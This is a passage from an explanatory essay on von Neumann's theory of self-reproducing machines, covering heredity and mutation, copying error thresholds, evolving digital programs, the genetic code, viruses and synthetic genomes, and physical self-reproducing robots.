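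| Description of D | None | Has a different payload and reproduces | Yes |

The timing of a change also affects how it is inherited. In the 1949 cycle, A reads one copy of the description and the offspring gets the other. A change that occurs before copying appears in both copies. If it occurs later, and only in the copy that A reads, the offspring has D′ but carries the description of D, so the next generation reverts to D. If it occurs only in the offspring's copy, D′ first appears one generation later.

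McMullin and colleagues think von Neumann was too strict about sterility. They agree that a change to the constructor's description will typically be fatal to the line. The offspring has a changed constructor, A′, which may read the description differently, and the line continues only if A′ builds another A′ from it. This happened in their Tierra experiment. It is possible, for example, when the change affects a lookup-table entry for a mark that the description never uses. A′ then builds exactly what A would have built from the same description, including the changed table. The new entry has an effect only if a later mutation puts that mark into the payload's description.

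A random change is more likely to leave reproduction intact when the payload takes up more of the description. If 9,000 of a description's 10,000 marks specify the payload, nine in ten single changes fall in that part. Taylor points out that von Neumann's design keeps the instructions for reproduction in a separate part of the tape, where changes to the payload's description cannot disturb them. A machine that copies itself by inspection might have no part that can change as safely. Taylor also sees an advantage in descriptions that list building steps, because a change to an early step can alter the whole product, while a change to a late one may only adjust a detail.

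### A minimum size for growth

A founder that carries a payload's description, but not the payload itself, produces offspring with more parts than it has. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum size can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and construction, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine making more capable ones.

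He guessed that the minimum would be millions of parts, if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds. He had no good estimate, but he expected someone to produce one before long. Counting parts was still his only measure of complexity, and he thought a proper definition would have to wait until people had studied some critical examples in detail. Physicists had similarly discussed simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the concepts of energy and entropy.

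As von Neumann said, the minimum number of parts depends on what counts as a part. It also depends on how much the surroundings do. Norton's 143-record constructor, for example, relies on a host network that it does not build. Any figure for the minimum must therefore come with a list of what the machine is given.

Passing the minimum does not ensure that complexity will keep growing. The founder's offspring gains a payload that the founder's description already specified. Later generations can gain more only if something adds to the description. The copier can pass on a longer description, but it does not produce the additions. In von Neumann's scheme, those have to come from random changes, most of which will be useless or harmful. People who propose a similar threshold for AI systems that improve themselves likewise have to explain where each improvement comes from.

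### Evolution as the real problem

Barry McMullin thinks von Neumann's main problem was how machines could evolve greater complexity, and that self-reproduction was only part of the answer. Most later researchers took the question to be how a machine can reproduce at all, a reading that McMullin calls the "von Neumann Myth", according to Taylor, who shares his view. Taylor adds that, because of this confusion, most research on what makes self-reproduction trivial has asked how much of the reproduction the object carries out itself. He thinks the number of different variants that can reproduce matters more for evolution.

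A machine can reproduce with far less than a universal constructor. On McMullin's reading, von Neumann wanted one because, if the constructor can build almost anything, the same A, B and C will serve for every payload. A lineage can then change from D to D′ to D″ without new machinery for reproduction. McMullin and colleagues call this *unlimited heredity*, meaning that indefinitely many variants can reproduce, whereas limited heredity allows only a few. They also warn that unlimited heredity is not enough for complexity to grow, because selection will keep a simple machine if every small change from it leads to something that reproduces less well.

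Von Neumann's own words mostly support McMullin. The Illinois lectures introduce the subject by contrasting machines with evolving organisms, and go straight from self-reproduction to mutation. But the manuscript on the grid model contains less than a page on evolution. In it, von Neumann suggested that a machine could contain devices that rewrite its description in response to events, so that its offspring would inherit the effects of its experience. He also suggested that conflicts between machines might lead to natural selection, though perhaps only under complicated conditions.

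Such conflicts expose a serious weakness in the grid machine, which can reproduce reliably only if the cells around it are inactive. Von Neumann expected "unforeseeable malfunctions" when its offspring ran into other active patterns. Two such machines might easily wreck each other before either could out-reproduce the other. The objection to McMullin's reading is therefore that von Neumann's machines are too fragile to evolve without help, even though their logic allows it.

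Von Neumann knew that organisms deal with faults very differently from machines. He estimated that the ten billion nerve cells of a human nervous system, each active about ten times a second, act about 2 × 10²⁰ times in 60 years. If any failure were fatal, a normal lifespan would require an error rate of about one in 2 × 10²⁰. He doubted that nerve cells achieved even one in 10¹³, the rate a computer of the time would have needed to run for seven hours without a mistake. Organisms must therefore keep working despite errors, by ignoring minor ones and bypassing damaged regions, which his grid machine cannot do.

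According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the computer versions are fragile, but the theory is not at fault. Cells follow the same general plan and are robust, and designers could add redundancy to the artificial versions, for example by giving several code words the same meaning. This is a fair defence of the plan, but it also means that the plan alone does not make a machine able to evolve, since it does not provide the redundancy.

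### How accurate the copying must be

Even a robust machine can't evolve if it loses its description through copying mistakes. Suppose that the description has N digits, and the copier gets each digit wrong with probability e, independently of the others. It copies one digit correctly with probability 1 − e, so the probability that it copies them all correctly is

Q = (1 − e)^N ≈ exp(−Ne)

The approximation is good when e is small, and Ne is the average number of mistakes per copy. With a million digits and an error rate of one in a million, the copier makes one mistake per copy on average, and about 37% of copies are perfect. With an error rate of one in a billion, 99.9% are perfect.

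A population can survive some bad copies if the sound machines reproduce faster than the faulty ones. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit for molecules that copy themselves. In a simple version of his argument, the original type leaves σ times as many offspring as the changed types do, and changed types never change back. Let x be the original type's share of the population, and count the offspring of a changed type as 1. In each generation, the number of originals is multiplied by σQ, and the whole population by σx + (1 − x). The share stays the same when these two factors are equal, which gives

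x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

This is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1, so N must be less than about (ln σ)/e, which is Eigen's *error threshold*. If the description is longer than this limit, the original type disappears even though it reproduces fastest.

With σ = 2 and an error rate of one in a million, the limit is about 693,000 digits, so a million-digit description is too long. Raising σ to 10 increases the limit only to 2.3 million digits, while making the copier ten times as accurate increases it to about 6.9 million. A lineage whose essential instructions keep getting longer must therefore copy them more and more accurately.

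In von Neumann's scheme, N needs to count only the digits where a mistake does harm. Suppose that A, B and C take up a million digits and the payload nine million, and that the error rate is one in ten million. About 90% of copies then have a perfect section for A, B and C, but only 37% are perfect throughout. The difference, about 54% of all copies, can still reproduce and have a changed payload for selection to act on. Much more accurate copying would produce few such variants, which would suit a designer who wanted to prevent evolution.

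### Programs that evolve

In 2001 McMullin and colleagues wrote that complexity stops growing in many known evolving systems, and that life on Earth was the only known system in which it apparently doesn't. Much of the evidence from artificial systems comes from computer programs that reproduce in a shared memory.

Thomas Ray began his simulated world, Tierra, with a self-copying program he had written by hand. Its descendants diversified as mutations altered their code, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) lists parasitism and symbiosis among the results. Avida, a later and similar system, gives programs extra running time if they perform useful calculations.

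Researchers later started both systems with programs that followed von Neumann's plan more closely, building their offspring by translating a separate description. In Avida, simpler programs that directly copied themselves displaced these programs. In Tierra, some descendants rapidly built many short, defective offspring, and the population collapsed. Evolution favoured the programs that reproduced fastest in the short term, even where the more elaborate plan might have had more potential.

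*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) recounts that self-copying programs of only two instructions often took over in Coreworld, a system from 1990. A more complex self-copying program that researchers added to Coreworld failed to spread, and mutations from its own copying eventually made it extinct.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs would appear if nobody supplied one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a language called BFF. BFF has only ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible byte values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, and then separated the halves. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner, and the experiment didn't reward any particular behaviour.

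Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers with a measure based on how well a file compressor could shrink the soup. The measure is near zero for random bytes and high when the soup is full of copies of something complicated. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, so self-copying programs were rarely present from the start. Takeovers still occurred in about half of the longer runs with mutation switched off and the pairings fixed in advance. They concluded that self-copying arises mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

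Two of them later helped to test this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that recognises a single self-copying program before it has spread. They compared the soup with a computer that simply generated random programs:

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random, with every byte equally likely | 29 million |
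| Random, with the byte frequencies that the soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Random, with instructions as half of the bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. The researchers chose the last two mixtures knowing what a self-copying program needs, so these figures do not show that chance alone works better than interaction. When they changed 1% of bytes at a time, with every byte equally likely, the search took 440 million programs. But with the right mixture of bytes, random change finds self-copying programs faster than the soup does. Much of interaction's contribution may therefore come from making useful instructions more common.

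Programs still spread only through interaction, because mutation changes each program separately. Knierim and colleagues also tried preventing programs from building up copied strings in many stages. Self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over.

How readily such programs appear depends on the language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the shortest self-copying program that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. In a variant, it was 25 bytes. Self-copying programs did not appear by chance in either language, even after billions of executions, though those that the researchers inserted by hand often took over. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that BFF's interpreter is fixed. These programs evolve their own way of copying, but they do not inherit or build the machinery that carries out their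 instructions, so they provide little evidence about von Neumann's minimum size for a constructor.

Complexity grew only to a limited extent after self-copying appeared. In one experiment with the language Forth, the programs kept changing but stayed broadly similar, and some very short ones hardly changed at all. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, favored more capable programs. They divided 524,288 random programs among 32 regions and tested the programs in each region on calculating a different polynomial. The programs were 32 bytes long and used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor. A program that passed the test had up to a 100% chance of interacting in that epoch, compared with 30% for one that failed, but it still had to copy itself.

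The first successful programs used their whole length for copying. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they had no room for calculations and overwrote programs that could calculate. Later, programs that needed only a few bytes to copy themselves replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose. In von Neumann's terms, the later programs had room for a payload, and their copying was less vulnerable to mutation because a random change was more likely to fall outside the part that reproduction depends on.

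Harder tasks also required some mixing between regions. Without it, programs solved nothing beyond first-degree polynomials. In the main experiment, 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, and solutions to easier tasks became starting points for harder ones. When the researchers gave the entire population a single task, the programs could solve at most the 15 simplest of the 32, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers. McMullin and colleagues' warning applies here, because a difficult solution may be out of reach if no useful step leads to it.

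Cicala and colleagues then replaced the evolved copying with a built-in operation that copied programs exactly. The programs solved more of the hard tasks because all 32 bytes were free for calculation. This is consistent with Taylor's suggestion that a good starting point for evolution would leave copying to the surroundings, where mutations cannot disrupt it. Even so, complexity eventually stopped increasing, which Cicala and colleagues attribute to the 32-byte limit and to the programs' inability to work together on a task. A larger version with 64 regions evolved programs that could calculate sixth-degree polynomials. Longer programs would have more room, but at the same mutation rate per byte they would also have more copying errors.

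## How a string of symbols comes to direct matter

The self-copying programs in these digital soups depend on an interpreter that they neither build nor inherit. Every description depends on something similar. On von Neumann's grid, the code 1010 produces a downward-pointing cell only because the grid's rule turns a blank square into such a cell after that sequence of pulses. On a grid with a different rule, the same four digits might produce something else, or nothing.

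A description therefore specifies a machine only in combination with a constructor that reads it, a code that pairs its marks with parts or building steps, and a stock of those parts. If any of these changes, the same marks may specify a different machine. This is why the original program in the Tierra experiment could not rebuild a descendant from the descendant's own description. Living cells are the best example of this combination because biologists know their marks, code and parts in detail.

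### From gene to protein

DNA is a long double chain whose units come in four kinds, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of this chain. Most genes specify proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions. A cell makes a protein as follows:

1. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies the gene's letters into a strand of messenger RNA, with U in place of T.
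2. A *ribosome*, a large assembly of RNA and protein, moves along the messenger three letters at a time. Each group of three is a *codon*.
3. Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids. One end of a transfer RNA pairs with a codon, and the other end carries an amino acid.
4. The ribosome joins each amino acid to the growing chain until it reaches a codon that means "stop".
5. The chain folds into the shape that enables it to do its job.

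A codon's own chemistry does little to determine which amino acid it stands for. The code lies in the transfer RNAs and in a separate set of enzymes that load amino acids onto them. The ribosome does not check whether the right amino acid is attached. François Chapeville, Fritz Lipmann and colleagues demonstrated this in 1962 by chemically changing the amino acid cysteine into another, alanine, while it was attached to its transfer RNA. The ribosomes then put alanine where the message had codons for cysteine.

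A few organisms have a slightly different code. In mycoplasmas, a group of very small bacteria, the codon UGA stands for the amino acid tryptophan, whereas in most organisms it means "stop". The message AUG GGU UGA AAA UAA therefore has two possible products:

| Codon | Most organisms | Mycoplasmas |
|---|---|---|
| AUG | methionine | methionine |
| GGU | glycine | glycine |
| UGA | stop | tryptophan |
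| AAA | (not reached) | lysine |
| UAA | (not reached) | stop |

Such differences are rare because changes to the code are usually fatal, as *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains. According to Luis Rocha, who studies complex systems, bacteria can make human proteins because they have the same code as people (*Syntactic Autonomy*, 1999).

### Pattee's cut between symbols and laws

The physicist Howard Pattee spent much of his career asking how molecules that obey ordinary physical laws can act as symbols. *The Physics of Symbols* (Pattee, 2001) starts from the fact that these laws allow only one outcome once the present state of a system is given. But a description requires alternatives, since a tape that could hold only one message would not specify anything. DNA provides them because its possible sequences have about the same energy, so the laws do not favour one over another. A sequence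 also stays the same however fast or slowly the cell reads it, while the motion of molecules depends on rates.

In Pattee's account, a type of flexible structure that physicists call a *non-holonomic constraint* connects the unchanging sequence to the moving molecules. His examples include latches, switches and enzymes. A car in an empty car park is subject to the same kind of constraint. Three numbers give its position and heading, but at any moment it can only roll and turn, not slide sideways. It can still reach any position, and where it ends up depends on the sequence of manoeuvres. Pattee argues that such a constraint steers the motion but leaves alternatives open, and a stored memory can select among them. For example, a ribosome could add any of the amino acids next, and the codon in the messenger RNA determines which one.

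Pattee calls the division between symbols and the matter they control the *epistemic cut*. His argument for it comes from von Neumann's work on measurement in physics. To predict what a system S will do, a physicist has to measure its starting state with a device M. Since M is a physical object too, the physicist could treat S and M as one larger system, but would then need another device to measure that, and so on. A full physical account of M is possible, but it no longer describes M as a measuring device. Pattee thinks the same is true of control. An account that tracked every atom in a ribosome and its messenger RNA could be completely correct without describing anything as a message or a reader.

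He insists that the cut belongs to our knowledge and does not divide the world into two kinds of stuff. In the cell, he places it at protein folding. The copying of DNA and the making of RNA and protein chains work the same way for every sequence. Two genes that differ by one letter go through the same steps, but their proteins may fold differently, and perhaps only one will work as an enzyme.

His other main idea is *semantic closure*. Genes control protein production only through enzymes and RNAs that the cell already has, and the cell made those from the same genes. The clearest case is the loading enzymes, which the cell makes by translating their genes with a code that would not exist without them. In von Neumann's notation, φ(A) specifies A only to a constructor that reads descriptions as A does.

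A closed loop is hard to start. Jesper Hoffmeyer, a Danish biologist, objects in *Life and Reference* that the epistemic cut makes it very difficult to see how life could have evolved at all. Pattee agrees that the origin is still a mystery and attributes the difficulty to semantic closure. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology*, a 2017 review of bacterial growth by Jun, Si and colleagues, compares the problem to an old rabbinic puzzle about where the first tongs came from if smiths need tongs to make tongs. Robert Rosen argued similarly against von Neumann that only a universal constructor can make another one. Jun and colleagues reply that mutations in its description could enable a rough constructor to build a slightly better one. This explains how constructors could improve, but not where the first rough constructor and its description came from. One candidate for an earlier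 stage is RNA that served as a template for its own copying, since template copying needs no code.

### Cues, not blueprints

On von Neumann's grid, the description lists the state of every cell in the new machine. In his 1948 lecture, von Neumann said that a natural gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues" rather than a complete description, and that his analogy between genes and instructions breaks down here. His scheme did not attempt this simplification, but he thought that investigating it was necessary to really understand the natural process.

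Rocha explains how cues can be enough to direct matter. A gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein but not how the chain folds, because the laws of physics determine the folding. Rocha therefore treats a genetic description as a set of starting conditions for material that organises itself. A gene for a chain of 100 amino acids needs only 300 letters and a stop codon. The finished protein has more than a thousand atoms, but the gene does not specify their positions.

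Parts that do more by themselves allow shorter descriptions, but they also limit what a constructor can make. Arbib made a similar trade-off when he gave each cell of his grid its own program. The genetic code can specify any chain of the 20 standard amino acids, including about 10¹³⁰ different chains of length 100, but nothing else.

Evolution also benefits when a description doesn't have to spell everything out. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that a description that does is easy to damage. Proteins tolerate more change. According to Pattee, many replacements of one amino acid by another make no significant difference to what a protein does, so working sequences may be plentiful, which would make one easier to find.

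The biologist Henri Atlan proposed that genes are better understood as data for the cell's machinery than as programs or descriptions. Rocha thinks this is a worse account, because it treats the cell as a computer that needs data. But they agree on the main point, that much of what shapes an organism is not encoded in its DNA.

### How closely a cell fits the scheme

Jun and colleagues hold that von Neumann's plan applies to every known cell. The match is good in outline, but each row of the table below is only an approximate match.

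| Von Neumann's part | Counterpart in a bacterium | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Description, φ | DNA | It leaves much to physics, and some stretches act directly, as places where proteins attach |
| Copier, B | The *replisome*, a group of enzymes that copies DNA | It can start a new copy before the last one is finished |
| Constructor, A | RNA polymerase, ribosomes, transfer RNAs and their helpers | It is many machines working at once |
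| Controller, C | Proteins that regulate growth, copying and division | There is no single unit, and control depends on food and other conditions |
| Payload, D | Proteins not needed for reproduction, such as those that resist an antibiotic | Some of them become essential when conditions change |

Biologists disagree about which part of the cell is the constructor. Al-Hashimi (2023) identifies it as the ribosome in *Turing, von Neumann, and the computational architecture of biological machines*. Jun and colleagues reject this because the working core of a ribosome is RNA, which ribosomes cannot make. RNA polymerase makes that RNA, but it is a protein, so ribosomes have to make the polymerase. Neither can reproduce alone, but with their helpers they can make each other. Jun and colleagues' reading is better, and it fits von Neumann's conclusion that a self-reproducing system can consist of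 parts that don't reproduce themselves.

Cells also depart from von Neumann's order of work, in which the machine either builds or copies at any one time. The bacterium *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, yet in good conditions it can divide every 20 minutes, because each new round of copying begins before the previous one ends. Jun and colleagues compare this to a factory that starts the next product while the last is still on the line. They list timing, the limits set by physics and chemistry, and responses to the surroundings as the main things missing from the model. Von Neumann put great effort into moving things around inside his machine, whereas a bacterium does this with almost no effort because molecules diffuse.

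Von Neumann's machine and a bacterium differ most deeply in how the offspring gets its body. Von Neumann's machine assembles a new machine from loose parts and then releases it. A bacterium grows and splits. Both daughters start with a piece of the old membrane and working ribosomes, so no cell has to build its first ribosome from DNA alone.

Some changes to the body can therefore pass to later generations without any change in the DNA. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn reported that when rows of tiny hairs on a single-celled *Paramecium* were reversed, its descendants had reversed rows too, for hundreds of generations. The old surface seems to guide the growth of the new one. Von Neumann's rule that offspring inherit only changes to the description is a good approximation for cells, but it has exceptions.

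### Schrödinger, Brenner and a missed connection

Von Neumann gave his public lecture in 1948, four years after Oswald Avery and colleagues identified DNA as the carrier of heredity in a bacterium, and five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published its structure. Biologists interested in theory were more likely to know *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger called the chromosomes a "code script" from which an all-seeing mind could tell whether an egg would become a hen, a beetle or a woman. He added that they were also the means of carrying out the plan, "architect's plan and builder's craft in one".

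Schrödinger described chromosomes as plan and builder in one. In *Schrödinger's belief in calculating an organism from chromosomes*, an interview recorded in 1994, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner said this was wrong because chromosomes contain only a description of the means, not the means themselves. He said von Neumann had made that distinction absolutely clear. Brenner was right about DNA, which cannot build a protein without ribosomes. Schrödinger did write that the egg would develop "under suitable conditions", which could include the machinery already in the egg. But if chromosomes are both plan and builder, there is no reason to look for a separate constructor.

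Von Neumann's lecture does not seem to have helped biologists find that constructor. In Web of Stories' *John von Neumann and the history of DNA and self-replication*, Brenner says that von Neumann and the pair of Watson and Crick knew nothing of each other's work, though anyone who reconstructed the history from published papers alone would conclude that Watson and Crick had depended on von Neumann. Brenner read the lecture in early 1952, as he recalls in Web of Stories' *Automata akin to living cells*, but he made the connection only when he saw the model of DNA. The chemist Linus Pauling attended the 1948 meeting and later tried to work out the structure of DNA, but according to Al-Hashimi he never referred to von Neumann's work.

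Brenner was recalling events from four decades earlier, but Al-Hashimi, and Jun and colleagues, also conclude that von Neumann had practically no influence on molecular biology. However, at least one leading geneticist, Lederberg, knew the theory.

Von Neumann's scheme required a separate copier, and cells turned out to have one, but biologists did not use this prediction. Nobody could have deduced from his argument that the genetic code has three-letter words or that transfer RNAs carry the amino acids.

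### Descriptions that borrow a constructor

A virus consists of a genetic description inside a protein coat. Its genes specify the coat and a few other proteins, but it has no ribosomes and makes nothing outside a cell. Inside a suitable cell, the host's ribosomes translate the virus's messages as readily as the cell's own because both use the same code. ΦX174, one of the smallest bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), has 5,386 letters of DNA and 11 genes. It relies on *E. coli* for its constructor and most of its copier.

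Other viruses supply more of their own machinery. Many RNA viruses have a gene for an enzyme that copies RNA from RNA, because their hosts lack a suitable one. The giant Tupanvirus, described in 2018, has genes for loading all 20 standard amino acids onto transfer RNAs. Viruses therefore depend on their hosts to different degrees, but every known virus needs its host's ribosomes. A virus fails Langton's test of self-reproduction because the cell interprets the viral genome.

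Synthetic genomes also raise the question of what the host cell contributes. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with such a genome. The researchers took the sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides* from a computer file, changed it slightly and made the DNA chemically. They then put the whole genome, about 1.08 million letters long, into a cell of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. That cell began to make the proteins the new genome specified, and its descendants were *M. mycoides* by every test the team applied.

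Several details fit von Neumann's scheme closely. One version of the genome failed because a single letter was missing from a gene that the cell needs to start copying its DNA. Von Neumann expected this kind of change, in the description of the reproductive machinery, to be lethal. The team also wrote names and quotations into the DNA in their own cipher. The cell copied these passages in every generation but built nothing meaningful from them, because it had no machinery to read the cipher. The recipient suited the genome because both species read UGA as tryptophan. *E. coli* would have stopped at each UGA and left many of the proteins unfinished.

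Nobody had synthesised the recipient cell, a fact omitted from headlines about "synthetic life". Its original material soon made up a negligible share of its descendants. Suppose it started with a million protein molecules and none broke down. After 30 rounds of division there would be about a billion descendants, and fewer than one in a thousand could contain even one of those molecules. But older ribosomes produced each new one, in an unbroken line back to the recipient. The experiment showed that a description can pass through a computer file and still direct a cell, and that the description needed a working cell to begin.

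A description can also work before anyone understands all of it. In 2016 the same institute reported a mycoplasma with a genome cut to 473 genes, and the researchers did not know what 149 of them did. A count of 473 is one of the best available figures for a minimal self-reproducing cell, though this cell lives in a rich broth that supplies much of what it needs.

By 2025 computers could write the descriptions as well as store them. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working whole genomes designed by AI. They used models trained on the DNA sequences of many organisms, much as language models are trained on text, to design new bacteriophages based on ΦX174. The team tested about 300 designs in bacteria, and 16 produced working phages. Some grew faster than ΦX174, and a mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that had become resistant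 to it. The team hoped such phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

The models generated short descriptions for a constructor they did not design, the bacterial cell, which has existed for billions of years. Tests in bacteria showed which designs worked. A bacterial genome is hundreds of times longer than that of a small phage and has to specify ribosomes and everything that supports them, so success with a small phage is weak evidence that the same approach would work for a whole cell.

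The report also raised concerns about misuse. As a precaution, the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. Venter urged extreme caution about any work that enhances viruses. Later in 2025, other researchers found that further training could restore part of what the developers had excluded, so this precaution is not enough by itself.

### Whether "description" is only a metaphor

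Some scientists and philosophers doubt that DNA describes anything. They argue that chemistry explains every step from gene to protein, so talk of symbols and reading may only reflect how observers like to think. Rocha replies that the same argument would rule out every theory that works at more than one level, including theories of self-organisation, which also depend on an observer who picks out patterns. He adds that without the symbolic level, biologists could not distinguish a cell from a network of chemicals that merely sustains itself.

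Another objection is that genes may carry information but are not special in doing so. If a gene carries information because differences in it go with differences in the organism, then the environment carries information too. The temperature of a crocodile's eggs, for instance, determines whether the young are male or female. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray have used such cases to argue that genes are one of many resources for development.

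Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the researchers behind the BFF experiments, takes the opposite view in a 2025 article in Nautilus. He thinks DNA is literally a program, since the cell follows instructions such as "if the next codon is CGA, add an arginine".

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes the middle position that genes literally code for the order of amino acids in proteins but not for the traits of whole organisms. The evidence favours this view. Adaptors translate codons into amino acids one by one, and Chapeville and Lipmann changed what a codon stood for by changing what its adaptor carried, without changing the message. Egg temperature affects a crocodile's sex, but no set of adaptors translates temperatures into parts. Nobody has found a comparable code that pairs stretches of DNA with the shape of a wing or the number of fingers. Those traits depend on how thousands of proteins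 and cells interact, starting from an egg that already has its own structure.

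## Physical machines that reproduce, and what they need from outside

The reproducing machines that engineers have built need something from outside, usually finished parts like those in von Neumann's reservoir, just as a virus needs a cell's ribosomes and a cell needs food. A self-reproducing system's *closure* is the share of its parts, energy and information that it supplies for itself. Closure allows comparisons between machines as different as a pair of wooden blocks and a factory on the Moon.

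### Parts, energy and information

In the summer of 1980, a team working for the US space agency studied whether a lunar factory could build copies of itself. Their report, in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), treats the free supply of advanced parts as a weakness of von Neumann's kinematic model. The part of the report called *Feasibility* sets three requirements for a system that would do without such help:

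- Matter: it can handle materials in every way that building itself requires.
- Energy: it can generate enough power, in a usable form.
- Information: it can command and control the whole process.

A system that meets all three still takes in sunlight and ore. A machine cut off from everything could not reproduce without breaking the laws of thermodynamics, so closure means only that the system gathers and processes its inputs unaided. The team measured shortfalls in closure with the *Tukey ratio*, the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of all the inputs a copy requires. A ratio of 4% corresponds to 96% closure.

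Closure of parts is difficult because the tools that make parts have parts too. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a fully closed factory must make all its own components and every tool it uses to make them. If its robots contain ball bearings, it needs a machine that makes ball bearings, and that machine may contain parts that nothing else in the factory can make.

Suppose that a first design has N kinds of part, and that the machinery for making each kind adds r new kinds on average. Those need machinery as well, so the full list is

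N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part, it stops growing at 2,000 when r = 0.5 and at 10,000 when r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it never stops growing. The NASA team stated this condition but did not know how small a closed set of machines could be.

They did know that a closed set exists, because the world's industry, run by people, makes all of its own machines. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro, who designed one of the study's two factories, also argued that existing machines contain finitely many kinds of part, which a finite number of machines can make. Their argument is correct, but that finite set of machines might be most of the world economy. Even a factory that can make every kind of part may make too few of some, or make them too slowly.

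The team proposed to work towards closure in four stages:

1. A robot builds a copy of itself from finished parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The new robot must then do the same, which the team called the fertility test.
2. The robot also builds other useful objects from finished parts.
3. The system receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and makes the parts itself, including the parts of its part-making machines.
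4. The system receives only ores and soil.

These stages are a useful scale for machines that people have actually built, most of which start with finished parts.

### Blocks, trains and tiles

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose made some of the earliest physical self-reproducing machines out of wood, between 1957 and 1959. The simplest, described in *From Idea to Reality*, uses two kinds of block, A and B, that can hook together as AB or BA. The blocks sit in a channel too low for them to pass one another. When someone shakes the channel from side to side, loose blocks collide without linking. But if the channel also contains a linked AB pair, the pair rotates the blocks that hit it into the right position to link, and more AB pairs form, while a BA pair produces only BA pairs.

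This is template copying, with no separate description. The pair passes on one of two arrangements. Shaking supplies the energy, but the copying depends mostly on the carefully cut shapes of the blocks. Penrose later built more elaborate units that could form chains of any length and copy them, much as a strand of DNA serves as a template.

Homer Jacobson, a chemist in New York, demonstrated reproduction with model trains in 1958. His "organism" was an A car followed by a B car, parked on a siding. The pair detected single cars going round the main track and switched the points to send one A and one B into the next siding, where the new cars formed a second organism. The A car held the assembly instructions in a device like a punched card, but every loose A car already had these instructions, so the parent didn't pass any on. Jacobson outlined a version that would copy the instructions but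 never built it. He called his models "simple assemblies of complex parts" and said that living things are the reverse.

In 2005, Saul Griffith, Dan Goldwater and Joseph Jacobson (a different Jacobson) reported in *Nature* an electronic system that could copy a longer pattern. Its tiles move at random on a cushion of air. Each tile is one of two colours and has latches and a small circuit programmed with a few rules. A string of five tiles gathers matching tiles from the loose ones and releases any that do not match, until it has a copy beside it. Five positions and two colours allow 32 different strings. If someone changes a tile in the original, its copies change too, but the system does not use the order of the colours as instructions for building anything else. It also needs a supply of tiles with their circuits and rules already in place.

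### Robots that assemble robots

Also in 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot that could lift the parts of its copy into place. It was a tower of four cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide. Each cube could swivel along a diagonal cut and had electromagnets that gripped its neighbours. The tower bent over, collected more cubes from fixed feeding points that people kept full, and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The cubes came with motors and processors, and the robot followed a preset sequence of movements, so it did not have to make components or write a description for its copy.

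Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, considered modules like these too complex to use in large numbers, so they divided the functions among simpler modules. The basic module is a 65-gram open cube. Other modules hold a battery and processor, a joint, or a gripper. A robot made of these modules moves like an inchworm across a lattice of the same open cubes.

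Robots build other robots to finish the work faster. Suppose that a robot must build a large cube from modules, fetching each module from one corner. If the cube's side doubles, the robot needs eight times as many modules and the average trip is twice as long, so the job takes about 16 times as long. If the robot first builds other robots, in proportion to the cube's side, the job takes only about eight times as long. If some of those robots are larger and carry larger blocks, it takes only four times as long.

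Abdel-Rahman and colleagues built the modules and a robot, but the robot built another robot only in simulation. A central computer holds the plan, and the robots go to pickup stations to collect finished modules and one task at a time. Neither a robot nor its copy carries the description. Neil Gershenfeld, who led the project, told MIT News that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at Columbia University with a single kind of module, a motorised bar with a battery and magnets at its ends. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Six bars crawled together into a flat shape, which dropped off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

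Wyder and colleagues allow a growing robot physical help only from robots made of the same parts. They also allow outside control, and a person at a keyboard steered every physical experiment. Folding the tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the researchers adjusted the ledge, an obstacle and the carpet while the operator learned to use the controls. In 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs with random commands, the flat shape formed 44.3% of the time and the tetrahedron never did. The researchers infer that the tetrahedron would have formed by chance with enough time, which may be true, but the human operator's success is poor evidence for it.

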